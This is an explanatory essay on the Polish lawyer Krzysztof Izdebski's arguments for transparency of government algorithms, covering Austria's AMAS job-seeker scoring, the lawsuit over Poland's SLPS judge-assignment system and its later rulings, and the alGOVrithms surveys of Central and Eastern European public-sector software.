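# Krzysztof Izdebski on algorithmic transparency in Polish and European government

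## Who Krzysztof Izdebski is and why he opposes secret government algorithms

Krzysztof Izdebski is a Polish lawyer who specialises in access to public information, which Polish law entitles anyone to request from a public body. Since about 2018, much of his work has concerned software. Governments in Poland and elsewhere in Europe use computer programs to assign judges to cases, choose whom to inspect and sort people who need help from the state, and they often keep secret how those programs work. Izdebski argues that such programs must be as open and accountable to the public as the officials whose work they do or support.

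Izdebski's background is in freedom of information and the prevention of corruption. POINT's conference speaker page, *Krzysztof Izdebski*, lists him as a board member of Fundacja ePaństwo, a Polish transparency organisation now called Fundacja Moje Państwo, and as Polish correspondent for the European Commission's anti-corruption report. By 2019 he was ePaństwo's policy director, according to the speakers' list of the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019*. ePaństwo had started a project called alGOVrithms in 2018, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Izdebski was the Polish co-author and one of the editors of the project's surveys of government software.

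He moved to the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Warsaw grant-maker and policy organisation, in November 2021, joining its forumIdei programme (Fundacja Batorego, *Sprawozdanie 2021*, 2022). His affiliations have overlapped since then. In March 2023 he was the foundation's legal and policy officer, but *alGOVrithms 3.0* (Škop, Vincze and colleagues, 2023) lists him under INPRIS, a Polish institute for law and society. Fundacja Batorego's *Sprawozdanie 2025* (2026) lists him on the management board from July 2025 and as the staff member for "Democratic Institutions". On 31 October 2026, an interview about Poland's Constitutional Tribunal described him as legal expert of the Batory Foundation and of the Open Spending EU Coalition (Rzeczpospolita, *Niszczenie TK, a nie naprawa*, 2026).

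### Automated decision-making, with and without AI

In *Do you know what your algorithms are up to*, an opinion piece from his years at ePaństwo, Izdebski defined automated decision-making (ADM) as automated reasoning that aids or replaces a decision process humans would otherwise carry out. Because the definition includes systems that only aid decisions, software that prepares or steers decisions counts as ADM even if an official signs every one.

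In *The Digital Battlefield for Democratic Principles*, a 2023 essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, Izdebski illustrates the idea with pandemic relief. The program takes a person's income bracket, job status, number of dependants and health conditions from public databases, weights and combines them, and grants or refuses the money.

Suppose the state pays a benefit to anyone who scores at least five points, with three points for low income, two for unemployment and one for each dependant. An unemployed person on a low income qualifies. A low-paid worker with one child scores four points and gets nothing, but would qualify with a second child. These results depend on people's decisions to count unemployment as much as two children and to set the threshold at five. The whole procedure is the algorithm, and the program text that carries it out is the source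 code.

This example could occur without artificial intelligence. Izdebski worries about both machine-learning systems, whose criteria change as they pick up patterns in data, and simpler tools that apply fixed criteria, because the refused applicant loses the same money either way. A definition based on the technology would also leave out the Polish system for assigning judges, which is not AI but affects the right to a fair trial.

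ePaństwo Foundation's second survey, *alGOVrithms 2.0* (2021), criticized officials for giving little thought to rules for simpler algorithms, although these significantly affected citizens' rights and obligations. In 2023, Škop and colleagues found that the EU governments they studied seemed to be waiting for the final European AI regulation and neglecting algorithms too simple for it to cover.

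### The argument for binding software to the standards of officials

Izdebski starts from the role software plays in government, calling digital tools "novel manifestations of the state". An official who refuses someone a benefit exercises public power, and a program that produces the refusal has the same effect on that person. For support, he cites a Polish court's ruling in the lawsuit over the assignment of judges that the algorithm was an "expression" of an official procedure and therefore public information. He also cites a 2021 report for the United Nations Human Rights Council, according to which technologies affect human rights regardless of what their users intend. If that is right, an agency's good intentions do not settle whether its software affects people's rights.

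Izdebski believes that in a democracy, public power must be open to view and the public must be able to hold state institutions to account. Few of the agencies he criticises would deny this in principle. They disagree with him about whether secret software breaks the rule, and most of his writing explains how it does.

One of Izdebski's objections is that algorithms give officials something to blame. In *Automated (Un)accountability*, an article for the Central European journal Visegrad Insight, Izdebski (2022) wrote that computer systems serve officials as "an excuse to wash their hands". His example is Carol Beer, the clerk in the British television comedy *Little Britain* who taps at a keyboard, glances at the screen and announces "computer says no". When a system for allocating nursery places in Wrocław made errors, local officials referred parents back to the company that had built it.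 Izdebski also speculates, with the words "we can imagine", that people accused of crimes in war might dilute their responsibility by blaming the equipment.

Secrecy also makes political choices look objective, even before anything goes wrong. A minister who announces a random draw of judges faces fewer questions than one who picks them by hand, even if nobody outside the ministry can check that the draw is random. Izdebski points out that the Ministry of Justice introduced the Polish system without consultation, alongside reforms that gave politicians more control over the courts, and kept the algorithm secret.

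His evidence from North Macedonia is more direct. A 2017 audit there showed that authorities had hand-picked judges in hundreds of cases important to the government while pretending that a computer had drawn them. He also cites a Czech algorithm that selected a sample of endorsement signatures in the 2013 presidential election. Auditors found irregularities in it, and a court concluded that they had not affected the result but had created a risk of wrongly eliminating candidates. Izdebski describes all of these cases as smokescreens for human malfeasance. That is too strong for the Czech case as he tells it, because a faulty sample is a good reason for outside checks but does not show that anyone used the algorithm to hide misconduct.

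From such cases he concludes that where people do not trust governing institutions, "there can be no trust in the tools they deploy." He argues that software passes decisions to whoever writes and runs the code. This is his reply to a hope he takes seriously, that watchdogs in corrupt countries might welcome software because it takes decisions out of corrupt hands. When a lottery is secret, the public has to trust its operator, which is the same institution people distrusted to begin with.

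Read literally, the claim is too broad, because a draw that outsiders could verify might deserve trust even under a government that didn't. Izdebski seems to accept this, since he goes on to say that digital tools can earn public trust if they have robust transparency and accountability mechanisms around them. The narrower, defensible claim is that a tool outsiders cannot check deserves no more trust than the people who run it.

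Algorithms can discriminate without anyone acting in bad faith. Public databases record how a country has treated people, so a program trained on them, or a rule someone derives from them, can repeat old patterns. Izdebski gives the example of a system asked to describe the ideal student, which would probably describe a man from a privileged part of society because such men have been eligible to study the longest. If the police have watched a minority more closely than other groups, the records will make that minority look more criminal. He considers place of residence particularly risky data, because a person who pays all their taxes may still draw extra scrutiny for living among people who don't.

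Izdebski also raises privacy concerns because ADM needs data about individuals. He argues that people who cannot avoid being watched by the state are less free to protest, associate or vote as they wish. He mentions the use of surveillance tools against peaceful protesters in Belarus and Russia, and apps through which citizens send the authorities photographs of badly parked cars. These concerns support limiting the data the state collects more than they support publishing algorithms, since publication would reveal how much data a system uses but would not in itself stop it from collecting too much.

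For these reasons, Izdebski holds that the standards of transparency and accountability that apply to traditional public authorities must also apply to their digital systems. Otherwise, an authority could avoid its duties by buying software. His proposals, including impact assessments and terms in procurement contracts, all follow from this principle.

### The Austrian scoring of job-seekers

Izdebski illustrates how discrimination can arise without intent with a program of Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) that gave women lower scores than men when all other characteristics were equal. His one-sentence account leaves out details that support his case for openness but complicate the point about women's scores.

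The AMS had worked on the program, known as AMAS, since 2016, and its advisers would have to use it from January 2021, according to a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). It was meant to help them judge a client's prospects. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, explain how it sorted people. The model predicted a client's short-term chance of getting at least 90 days' work within seven months, and their long-term chance of getting at least 180 days' work within two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% went into group A and were to receive less support, since they would probably find work anyway. People with a long-term chance below 25% went into group C, which the AMS would pass to outside providers. Everybody else went into group B, the target of the agency's training and other measures.

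*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that in the model the AMS documented, being female lowered the score by 0.14, and care obligations counted only for women. The documented model was a logistic regression, so a coefficient of −0.14 lowers the logarithm of the odds by that amount, which multiplies a woman's odds of finding work by about 0.87. If a man had a predicted chance of 67%, just inside group A, an otherwise identical woman would have a chance of about 64% and be placed in group B.

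In that instance the lower score would get her more help. A lower score would reduce a woman's support only near the bottom of the scale, at the border between groups B and C. When Achterhold and colleagues ran the model on data about young job-seekers in Vienna, it misclassified more than 30% of them and tended to place women wrongly in the high-chance group, which the agency does not prioritise. The model was gender-biased, as its critics had said, but in this sample women stood to lose help because it rated their chances too high. The negative weight that Izdebski cites is real, but it is a poor guide to who would have gone without help. To find this out, the researchers needed the coefficients and a record of what later happened to people, which is more than publishing the code alone would provide.

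The division into three groups also reflected a policy choice. Johannes Kopf, who heads the AMS, defended the system as a way to avoid spending on people whom support would not ultimately help. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation on the site of the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for people with medium ones, so the choice to favour the middle group had weaker support than the percentages suggested. AlgorithmWatch's *Mind The Algorithm* describes the program as a way to carry out a political decision, which the people who made it must justify. Izdebski's point about false objectivity applies to AMAS at least as well as his point about discrimination does.

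AMAS was never used nationwide. The data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, and the AMS had to delete everything it had built, according to *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* on the news site VOL.AT. Kopf said in the same article that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then. So by the agency's own account, Izdebski's main case of discrimination involved one of the simpler tools that governments have been slow to regulate.

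### Two objections

Human discretion is also opaque. An employment adviser might favour men on a hunch and leave no trace of it, whereas anyone can read a written coefficient of −0.14 and object to it. Achterhold and colleagues list greater transparency and accountability among the advantages that scholars have expected from algorithmic profiling, along with consistent results across decision-makers.

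This objection is a good argument against banning ADM, but Izdebski does not propose a ban. He says that many digital tools hold promise for open government. The objection also supports his demand for disclosure, because a written rule is easier to inspect than a clerk's mind only once the authority has released it. The AMS, Austria's employment agency, disclosed only part of its system, so Austrians were debating it from an incomplete description. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, reported that the agency had released two of its 96 statistical models. Achterhold and colleagues add that the published regression was meant to represent the procedure actually in use, which was different.

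Machine learning makes the objection harder to answer, because a refused applicant may not learn much from a published model whose criteria keep changing. Izdebski goes beyond publication and calls for constant, independent scrutiny of how a system operates, though this would be more useful to an auditor than to the applicant.

Another objection is that the official remains legally responsible regardless of the algorithm's output. Kopf argued in 2019 that AMAS did not break the European ban on purely automated decisions because case workers could overrule it. Austria's Federal Administrative Court agreed on 1 September 2025, finding the system lawful under data protection rules because advisers kept full authority to decide (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025).

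Izdebski's writings suggest a reply based on what happens in practice. Carol Beer is presumably responsible for her decisions too, but the joke is that she behaves as if she were not. Izdebski wrote that public officials often have no knowledge of how their tools work. An official without that knowledge has little basis for overruling a score. Loi and Spielkamp call this "imperfect delegation" in *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*. Human accountability suffers when responsibility is spread over several parties, or when people accept a system's output because it induces them to or because they know too little to question it.

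Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that an adviser's freedom to disagree with a discriminatory score "would be no defense", since EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. The 2025 judgment dealt with data protection, so it does not affect her point. The court also had no experience of mandatory use to draw on, because AMAS was stopped four months before that was due to begin, and nobody knows how often advisers would have overruled it.

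## The lawsuit over the algorithm that assigns Polish judges

ePaństwo, the foundation where Izdebski worked, went to court over the System Losowego Przydziału Spraw (SLPS), the Ministry of Justice program that has assigned cases to judges in Poland's common courts since January 2018. Judges differ in how they read the law and how severely they sentence, so anyone who can choose the judge has some influence over the outcome. A random draw removes that influence if nobody can decide who takes part, predict the result or repeat the draw until they like it. Under the Polish rules quoted in an opinion at the Court of Justice of the EU, an IT tool allocates cases to reporting judges, who lead the work on them, by means of a random number generator.

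SLPS drew suspicion because of its timing and because the Ministry of Justice ran it. The ministry is part of the executive, and the state is a party to every public prosecution. In *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, a case study by the Digital Freedom Fund, which funds digital rights lawsuits, Izdebski said that many judges had long favoured a technical solution for allocating cases. But he said this one came from a government that "had been trying to undermine judicial independence", and that the judges were as unhappy about it as his foundation was. *Poland*, Mileszyk and Tarkowski's (2020) country chapter for AlgorithmWatch, found that secrecy made it difficult to establish what the system was like or what effect it had.

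### How SLPS picks a judge

The procedure is now public, at least as the ministry describes it. The Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021) sets it out as a series of numbered rules. Each court department sorts its cases into categories, and SLPS keeps a workload figure for every judge in each category. For a case that needs a reporting judge, the program does roughly the following:

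1. It loads the department's judges for that category. It leaves out judges whose share of cases is zero, judges barred from this particular case, most judges on an absence of more than three days, and judges whom a user has removed with a slider marked "Exclude from the draw".
2. It ranks the remaining judges by workload, lightest first.
3. It puts the top half of the ranking, rounded up, into a pool. The pool has a maximum size, which is four in the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025).
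4. It shuffles the pool, generates a random number and divides it by the size of the pool. The remainder plus one gives the position of the judge who gets the case.
5. It adds the cost of the case to that judge's workload, then subtracts the lowest workload in the group from everybody's, so that the figures show differences between judges and not totals.

The cost is usually the weight of the case, multiplied by an absence factor and divided by the judge's share of cases. Each case therefore counts double for a judge on a half share, who receives about half as many. The absence factor is 252 / (252 − days absent), counting working days over the past year at most, and is capped at 4. Without this factor, a judge returning from long sick leave would have the lightest workload in the department and would be in the pool for case after case.

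In an example with invented numbers, six judges are available for a case of weight 2. Judge A works on a half share and was absent for 42 days.

| Judge | Workload before the draw | After the draw | After subtracting the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| F | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Half of six is three, so A, B and C enter the pool and the other three judges cannot get this case. Suppose the shuffle puts the pool in the order B, C, A and the random number is 47. Dividing 47 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which selects the third judge in that order, A. The case counts for 2 × 1.2 / 0.5 = 4.8 points against A. B, C and D form the pool for the next case.

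The draw is therefore random only among the less busy judges, and the settings determine which judges those are. If someone had used the slider to exclude B and C beforehand, four judges would have remained and the pool would have been A and D. Judge D's chance would have risen from zero to one half, even with a random number generator that worked properly.

The 2025 description includes a stronger setting, called "building a docket". When it is switched on for a judge ranked first or second, that judge normally takes three of the four places in the pool and so has a 75% chance of getting the case. A department may have good reasons to fill a new judge's docket quickly, but an outsider needs to know who switched the option on, and when, to tell whether a given draw was fair.

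### From the request to the judgment

None of this was public when ePaństwo asked for the algorithm. In *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, Mazur dates the start of the proceedings to 2017, when the ministry was still testing SLPS. The ministry refused the request, treating the algorithm as a technical matter not covered by the right to public information. The foundation replied that citizens were entitled to it and also cited the right to a fair trial, since the system determines who judges them. In September 2018 the administrative court in Warsaw dismissed the foundation's claim.

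The foundation appealed with a €2,889 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund. Vink (2021) writes in *Access to government algorithms in Poland* that Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, filed a supporting brief in December 2020.

The ePaństwo Foundation was the party to the case, and Izdebski spoke for it in public. He told the Digital Freedom Fund that the case was strategic because the region had a serious problem with the transparency of automated systems, and that he hoped the case would set an example for colleagues in other countries. The foundation also used the lawsuit to interest journalists and members of parliament in regulating public-sector algorithms.

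On 19 April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court (NSA) ruled for the foundation in case III OSK 836/21. The court noted that the minister's regulation laid down the principles the system should follow but did not explain how the application actually worked. The algorithm does explain it, as a sequence of steps that ends with a particular judge hearing a particular case. How an authority appoints a judge is public information, and the NSA held that it stays public information when a program carries out the steps. The information was technical "due solely to technological progress", in the passage that the Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) quotes. (Moje Państwo is ePaństwo under its present name.)

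This reasoning supports Izdebski's principle that buying software does not free an authority from its duties, and it applies well beyond the assignment of judges. Geburczyk's (2022) approving commentary, *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna*, explains that it covers the data an authority processes, where they come from, the parameters and the operations. However, the algorithm must be strictly related to the functioning of a public authority, and agencies can still argue about which of their programs meet that condition.

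Mazur read the judgment more narrowly. The NSA did not decide whether the ministry could release the algorithm, or in what form. It also left open whether the source code was public information, because the foundation's case did not raise the point. Formally, the foundation had won a ruling that the algorithm was public information. That still mattered a great deal, because an authority that holds public information has to release it or issue a formal refusal, which the applicant can challenge on its merits. The ministry could no longer dismiss the request by saying that the law on public information did not apply.

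It published the algorithm in September 2021, as 46 pages of text and diagrams. By then, the foundation had been requesting it for about four years, and SLPS had been assigning judges for more than three and a half years.

### What a description leaves unproven

Moje Państwo asked Jan Żankowski, an engineer at the foundation, to read the released document, which the ministry had fought to withhold. He found gaps, such as missing diagrams of the database tables that the rules refer to, but concluded that a programmer could understand the procedure and write code to implement it. The document also revealed the exclusion slider, which Żankowski found disturbing. He asked who controlled it and under what rules.

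His larger doubt was whether any document could prove that the draws were honest. Even if the ministry published the source code, he wrote, people could reasonably suspect that its computer was running a slightly different program, that somebody was repeating draws until the desired judge came up, or that the random numbers were not quite random. He thought the system could earn full public trust only if the ministry also disclosed the inputs, such as the list of judges and their shares of cases, and took its randomness from a public source like the day's lottery results or share prices.

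The illustration above shows why he asked for both. With the ranking, the order of the pool and the number 47, anybody could redo the division and confirm that the case belonged to judge A. SLPS saves the random number for each case, but the division would give the same result even if an operator had discarded two earlier numbers that favoured B and C. If the draw used a lottery result, which nobody at the ministry can choose, and the inputs were fixed beforehand, an operator would have no numbers to discard.

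Source code would show whether the programmers had implemented the rules that the Polish Ministry of Justice described. In reply to a parliamentary question, the ministry listed faults in SLPS, including one that allowed a case to go into the draw again if its category had been deactivated after registration. The ministry said that this happened only incidentally, had a negligible effect on the allocation of cases, and was fixed in version 1.17. Anyone reading the code might have found such a fault, whereas the description shows what the designers intended, which is usually correct even where the program is not.

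To find out whether somebody had excluded a judge an hour before a sensitive case came up, an investigator would need records of who changed which setting and when, and an independent person with access to the machine to confirm that the records are complete.

Descriptions of the algorithm also go out of date. The Polish Ministry of Justice put version 1.12 into use on 17 September 2021, just as the public was first seeing the algorithm, and the ministry's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021) for that version is dated 14 October. Version 1.18 went live on 24 June 2025, and the ministry's extract describing it is dated 3 November. The ministry deserves some credit for continuing to publish, since a single release in 2021 would reveal little about the present system.

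Another organisation sought the source code in a separate case and won. In its judgment of 26 May 2022 (III OSK 1189/21), the NSA treated information on how judges receive cases as information about how public authorities operate. It reasoned that software can now replace people in public tasks, well beyond making their work easier.

That victory has had much less effect than the first one. When a Warsaw court questioned SLPS in February 2025, it wrote that judges were receiving cases "without knowledge of the source code" (EUR-Lex, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie*, 2025). In 2026, some four years after the judgment, EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* still described the code as unpublished. The Polish Ministry of Justice, however, has told parliament that the algorithm is public. It also wants an independent body to audit the security of SLPS, but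 was still preparing the order for that audit at the time.

### Uneven workloads and claims of manipulation

Critics have accused SLPS of distributing work unfairly and of letting somebody steer cases. The evidence for the first charge is much stronger. Some judges complained that they were getting more than their share of cases. According to the sociologist Alek Tarkowski, the ministry admitted in mid-2018 that the system had faults and assigned cases unequally to some judges, and promised to change the algorithm.

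The state audit office, NIK, reached a harsher conclusion in 2020. The project was meant to build a system, SLPS, that allocated cases randomly and evenly. In the passage Mazur quotes, the auditors found that defects in the delivered system and functions that had never fully launched made this impossible to achieve before the audit ended. At the time, the ministry was still refusing to let anyone see how SLPS worked. The auditors' finding concerns a badly executed IT project, though, and a program can distribute cases unevenly without anyone intending it.

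There is weaker evidence for claims that the assignments were steered. Moje Państwo mentioned media reports that SLPS had repeatedly assigned the same judge to politically sensitive trials of the same person. Such coincidences are fairly common when the pool of judges is small. If the same four judges are in the pool for two cases, one judge will get both a quarter of the time. The true figure is often lower, because the first case adds to that judge's workload, but Polish courts handle so many cases that some odd runs are bound to turn up. Finding out whether politically sensitive cases produce more of these runs than chance would requires records of a large number of draws. The foundation sued to get a report from the ministry on all draws made so far, and the suit was pending before the NSA in September 2021.

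The most direct accusation comes from the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek. In October 2025 he said that judges had called the system "ziobrolotek", after the Totolotek lottery and Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it. In remarks reported by 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he said they used the name because one person in the ministry could determine who got which case, a claim he attributed to IT specialists. They may be right, and it would fit the worries about sliders and repeated draws. But that would not prove that anyone had steered cases, and Żurek is better placed than anyone to publish proof because his ministry holds the records.

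Żurek announced on the same occasion that SLPS would draw only the reporting judge. The head of the department would choose the other two judges on a three-judge panel under a set procedure. This reduces what a manipulated draw could achieve, but gives one person discretion over two of the three seats.

### Two rulings in 2026

Polish courts have since gone further on data about individual draws, though the man who requested the data received none. He was the accused in a criminal appeal in Zamość and wanted to know how SLPS had chosen his judge. In November 2025 he asked the president of the court for the identities of the operators who had entered the data, the judge's share of cases and days of absence, the cost of the case, the pool, the judge's position in it and the workload before the draw. The president replied that a request about one's own case does not concern public information.

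In *II SAB/Lu 183/25*, decided on 3 February 2026, the provincial administrative court in Lublin (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie) agreed with the president and dismissed the complaint. It accepted that SLPS reports, parameters and indicators are in principle public information because, although they aren't source code, they are legally an integral part of the mechanism of the draw. Żankowski had wanted this kind of input data opened in 2021. The complainant lost because he was pursuing a private interest. The court considered that he could read the draw report in his case file and use criminal procedure to challenge the judge, and that freedom of information law was not an auditing tool for litigants.

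It makes some sense to stop litigants from using information requests to get around criminal procedure, but the result is odd. On this reasoning, a watchdog could request the data behind strangers' cases, while the accused, who has the strongest reason to check, could not request the same data about his own. Access to the case file also may not give him everything he asked for, since a draw report may not contain details such as the operators' identities.

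The other ruling came from the Court of Justice of the EU, in case C-159/25. The college of the Warsaw regional court, one of its governing bodies, had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS had drawn a replacement. The regional court asked whether a bench formed in this way was an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It considered the release arbitrary and contrary to Polish rules. It also objected that a member of the executive had developed SLPS, that the algorithm's code and operation were not open to checking, and that the system failed to give judges an even workload.

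On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann advised the court that the main problem was the human decision before the draw. In his view, EU law rules out national legislation that lets a college take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons, even if the judge consents. He considered a random draw without human intervention acceptable if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He did not propose a separate answer on the secret code. EU Law Radar reads the opinion as treating the code's secrecy as part of whether the safeguards are adequate.

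The court accepted the reassigned panel on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the court held that a panel drawn by computer after a judge is released at her own request counts as an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law, even if that judge cannot legally contest the reassignment. The newspaper adds that the court wanted SLPS to operate on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary application and interference by unauthorised people.

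This outcome suits the Polish government, since a ruling that such benches were unlawful could have called a very large number of judgments into question. It helps campaigners for disclosure less, because the ministry can point to its published description as the transparent rules the court meant. But the description cannot show whether anyone has interfered with a draw, so the requirement to exclude interference is the better argument for opening the logs and carrying out the outside audit.

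## The alGOVrithms surveys of Central and Eastern Europe

Everyone in the dispute over SLPS, the system that assigns Polish judges to cases, at least knew that it existed. In November 2018 ePaństwo and its partners in the region began looking for other programs governments were using to make decisions about citizens. They published a survey in 2019, and a changing group of partners produced two more.

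| Edition | Countries | Izdebski's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Czechia, Georgia, Hungary, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia | Co-author |
| March 2021 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Poland | Polish author; co-editor with Art Alishani of Open Data Kosovo |
| March 2023 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, Poland | Polish author; co-editor with Ariana Gjuli of Open Data Kosovo |

According to *alGOVrithms*, CRTA's page on the 2019 edition, each country had its own researchers: ePaństwo in Poland, KohoVolit.eu in Czechia and Slovakia, IDFI in Georgia, K-Monitor in Hungary and CRTA in Serbia. Izdebski therefore did not personally investigate the Hungarian police or the Macedonian courts, although as an editor he shares responsibility for the two later reports' claims about them.

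The researchers coined the word "alGOVrithm" for the systems they were looking for. In 2021 the ePaństwo Foundation defined it as an automated selection or filtering process that authorities use in decision making and whose output "directly or indirectly influences the citizens' well-being". In 2023 Škop and colleagues dropped the words about selection and filtering. They also required the influence on well-being to be direct, but allowed an authority's use of the process to be indirect. The 2023 edition includes a Czech program for issuing weather warnings, which would have fit the earlier definition poorly because it does not select or filter anyone.

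The surveys kept much the same method, though their wording and partners changed. The researchers read public documents, sent freedom of information requests and interviewed officials and experts. In 2021 they often did the interviews first, to find out what they could request. Their questionnaire covered whether authorities used such software, how each system worked, what rules governed it, who had created it and under what contract, who could see it, and who checked its accuracy or heard complaints.

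### What the researchers found in 2019

None of the six countries had an overall policy on these systems. IDFI's *alGOVrithms* (2019), the Georgian partner's summary, adds that the researchers found no institution that oversaw the systems or even knew which ones existed. Coordinating authorities such as prime ministers were unaware that bodies under them already used algorithms. Škop reports in *alGOVrithms* that some offices replied only that they used computers, so some algorithms were surely involved.

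The researchers could not get access to the code anywhere. Slovakia's Judiciary Council told them it did not have the source code of its own tool, which belonged to an outside company. The only external audit the researchers found in six countries was of Serbia's system for assigning judges, and the EU had carried it out as the donor. These negative findings are fairly reliable where they concern policies, since a government with a policy on algorithms has little reason to hide it.

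Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, did address automated decisions directly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The authors thought it seldom applied to the systems they had found, because an official took part in the decision or because the algorithm did not directly affect a citizen's situation. Even Prague's speed cameras seemed to fall outside it, since a municipal police officer was supposed to look at every case.

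The cameras lead to around 300,000 fines a year, according to the ePaństwo Foundation. At one minute per fine, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, about what three officers work in a year. An officer working at that speed could compare a number plate with a photograph but could hardly investigate whether the device had measured correctly. If that is enough human involvement, an authority can avoid Article 22 with very little effort. The Court of Justice of the EU later made this harder when it held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else draws strongly on it.

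### Four systems

The city of Wrocław used software from an outside company to allocate children to nurseries and kindergartens. Izdebski described it in English as a tool for recruiting staff, probably because the Polish word *rekrutacja* also means admissions. The Eticas Foundation reports that the algorithm malfunctioned and assigned hundreds of children to the wrong preschools. One parent told a local news station that families had to organise on social networks, compare results and collect the errors themselves, while officials who could not explain the process sent them to others who couldn't either.

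There is no obvious good reason to keep such a procedure secret. A few dozen French cities publish their criteria for daycare places, and most assign points to each criterion, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In French daycare, algorithms attempt to fight cronyism*. A parent who has the list can add up their child's score and spot a mistake without finding other parents online. Wrocław's municipal IT centre has since invited bids for a new nursery recruitment and billing system in *Wdrożenie systemu rekrutacji i rozliczeń do żłobków oraz jego utrzymanie* (2026), a notice in TED, the EU's procurement journal.

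STIR is a system for detecting tax fraud at Poland's national clearing house, KIR, which handles payments between banks. It calculates a risk indicator that the authorities can use as grounds for blocking a taxpayer's bank account. The law that created STIR keeps its algorithm secret for security reasons.

Summary results are public. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) lists 41 frozen accounts belonging to 23 entities in 2018, and 537 accounts belonging to 113 entities in 2019. The 2019 accounts held over 67 million zlotys, and the state saved an estimated 584 million. The estimated savings are nearly nine times the amount frozen, so most of them must come from an assumption about fraud that would otherwise have happened. These figures do not show how many of the 113 entities had done nothing wrong.

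STIR has not become more open. In *Kto, do czego i jak korzysta z AI?*, a survey for the transparency group Watchdog Polska, Zemełka (2026) reports that neither the Ministry of Finance nor KIR would provide information about it. Zemełka finds it hard to believe that STIR doesn't count as AI under the EU AI Act, but cannot show that it does because nobody will discuss how it works.

In 2010 all 34 courts in North Macedonia replaced manual assignment of cases to judges with a program called ACCMIS. The ePaństwo Foundation does not name the program's developer or describe how it picks a judge. Court presidents could look at the database but supposedly could not change it. People began to suspect manipulation when a special prosecutor's cases against high officials went to judges with close ties to VMRO-DPMNE, then the ruling party.

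After a change of government, the Ministry of Justice audited the three most powerful courts. The audit, which Izdebski cites, found that the court presidents had been hand-picking judges. The former president of Skopje's criminal court was sentenced to three years and six months for distributing about 50 cases this way. By 2021, nobody else had gone to prison for abusing ACCMIS.

The program may have worked correctly, since the court presidents bypassed it. Publishing the source code would not have exposed them, but comparing the court's list of cases with the program's record of draws might have, because a hand-assigned case would be missing from the record. The survey is inconsistent about what happened afterwards. It describes the system as suspended "even to this day", but also cites a former minister who said that checks in seven courts in 2019 had found ACCMIS distributing the cases.

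**Covid subsidies in Poland.** During the pandemic, the Polish authorities used an anti-fraud program to check companies that received state aid. It compared their statements with tax and social insurance records and looked for oddities, such as a subsidy too large for the number of employees. It also examined how firms spent the money. AlgorithmWatch's *Anti-fraud algorithm is silently controlling COVID-19 subsidies in Poland* adds that the program assessed whether the pandemic or poor management had caused a company's revenue to fall.

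Even an accountant with all the company's books would find that question difficult. If a café lost 60% of its sales in the spring of 2020, the cause could have been the lockdown, a new competitor or both, and tax records would show only the loss. However, officials first asked a flagged company for a written explanation, which gave its owner a chance to point out any mistake the program had made.

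The Polish Development Fund, which granted the subsidies, described these checks to the press. ePaństwo asked the Central Anticorruption Bureau who had built the system, how the authorities had chosen the contractor, what the contract said, how much it cost and who checked that it worked. The bureau refused to answer any of these questions, saying the information was classified. The foundation challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Warsaw and was still waiting for a hearing when the survey came out in March 2021. The survey records no errors by this program, but outsiders had so little information that they had no good way of finding any.

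### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Authorities that refused to open their systems cited copyright, a supplier's ownership or security. Copyright is the weakest of these reasons because it protects the text of a program, and an authority can explain how it ranks children for nursery places without copying that text.

Ownership is a bigger practical problem, because an authority cannot release code it doesn't have. In Prague, the company that supplied the speed cameras owns the code, and the city cannot change the system without the company's help. The contracts are public, but they do not mention the algorithms. But the authorities agreed to such terms when they bought the software, so the ownership problem is a reason to write better contracts.

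The security argument is much better. Under a hypothetical rule, STIR might flag any company that made three transfers above 50,000 zlotys in a day. If the rule were published, a fraudster would transfer 49,000 at a time, and honest taxpayers would have to cover the lost revenue.

However, how much a cheat can gain from knowing a rule depends on what the rule measures. The Polish town of Świdnik looks for residents missing from rubbish collection declarations by comparing the declarations with data from the registry office, the welfare centre, nurseries and schools. In 2019 it found more than 1,300 people this way. The method still works although it is public, because a family that wanted to hide a child would have to keep the child out of school.

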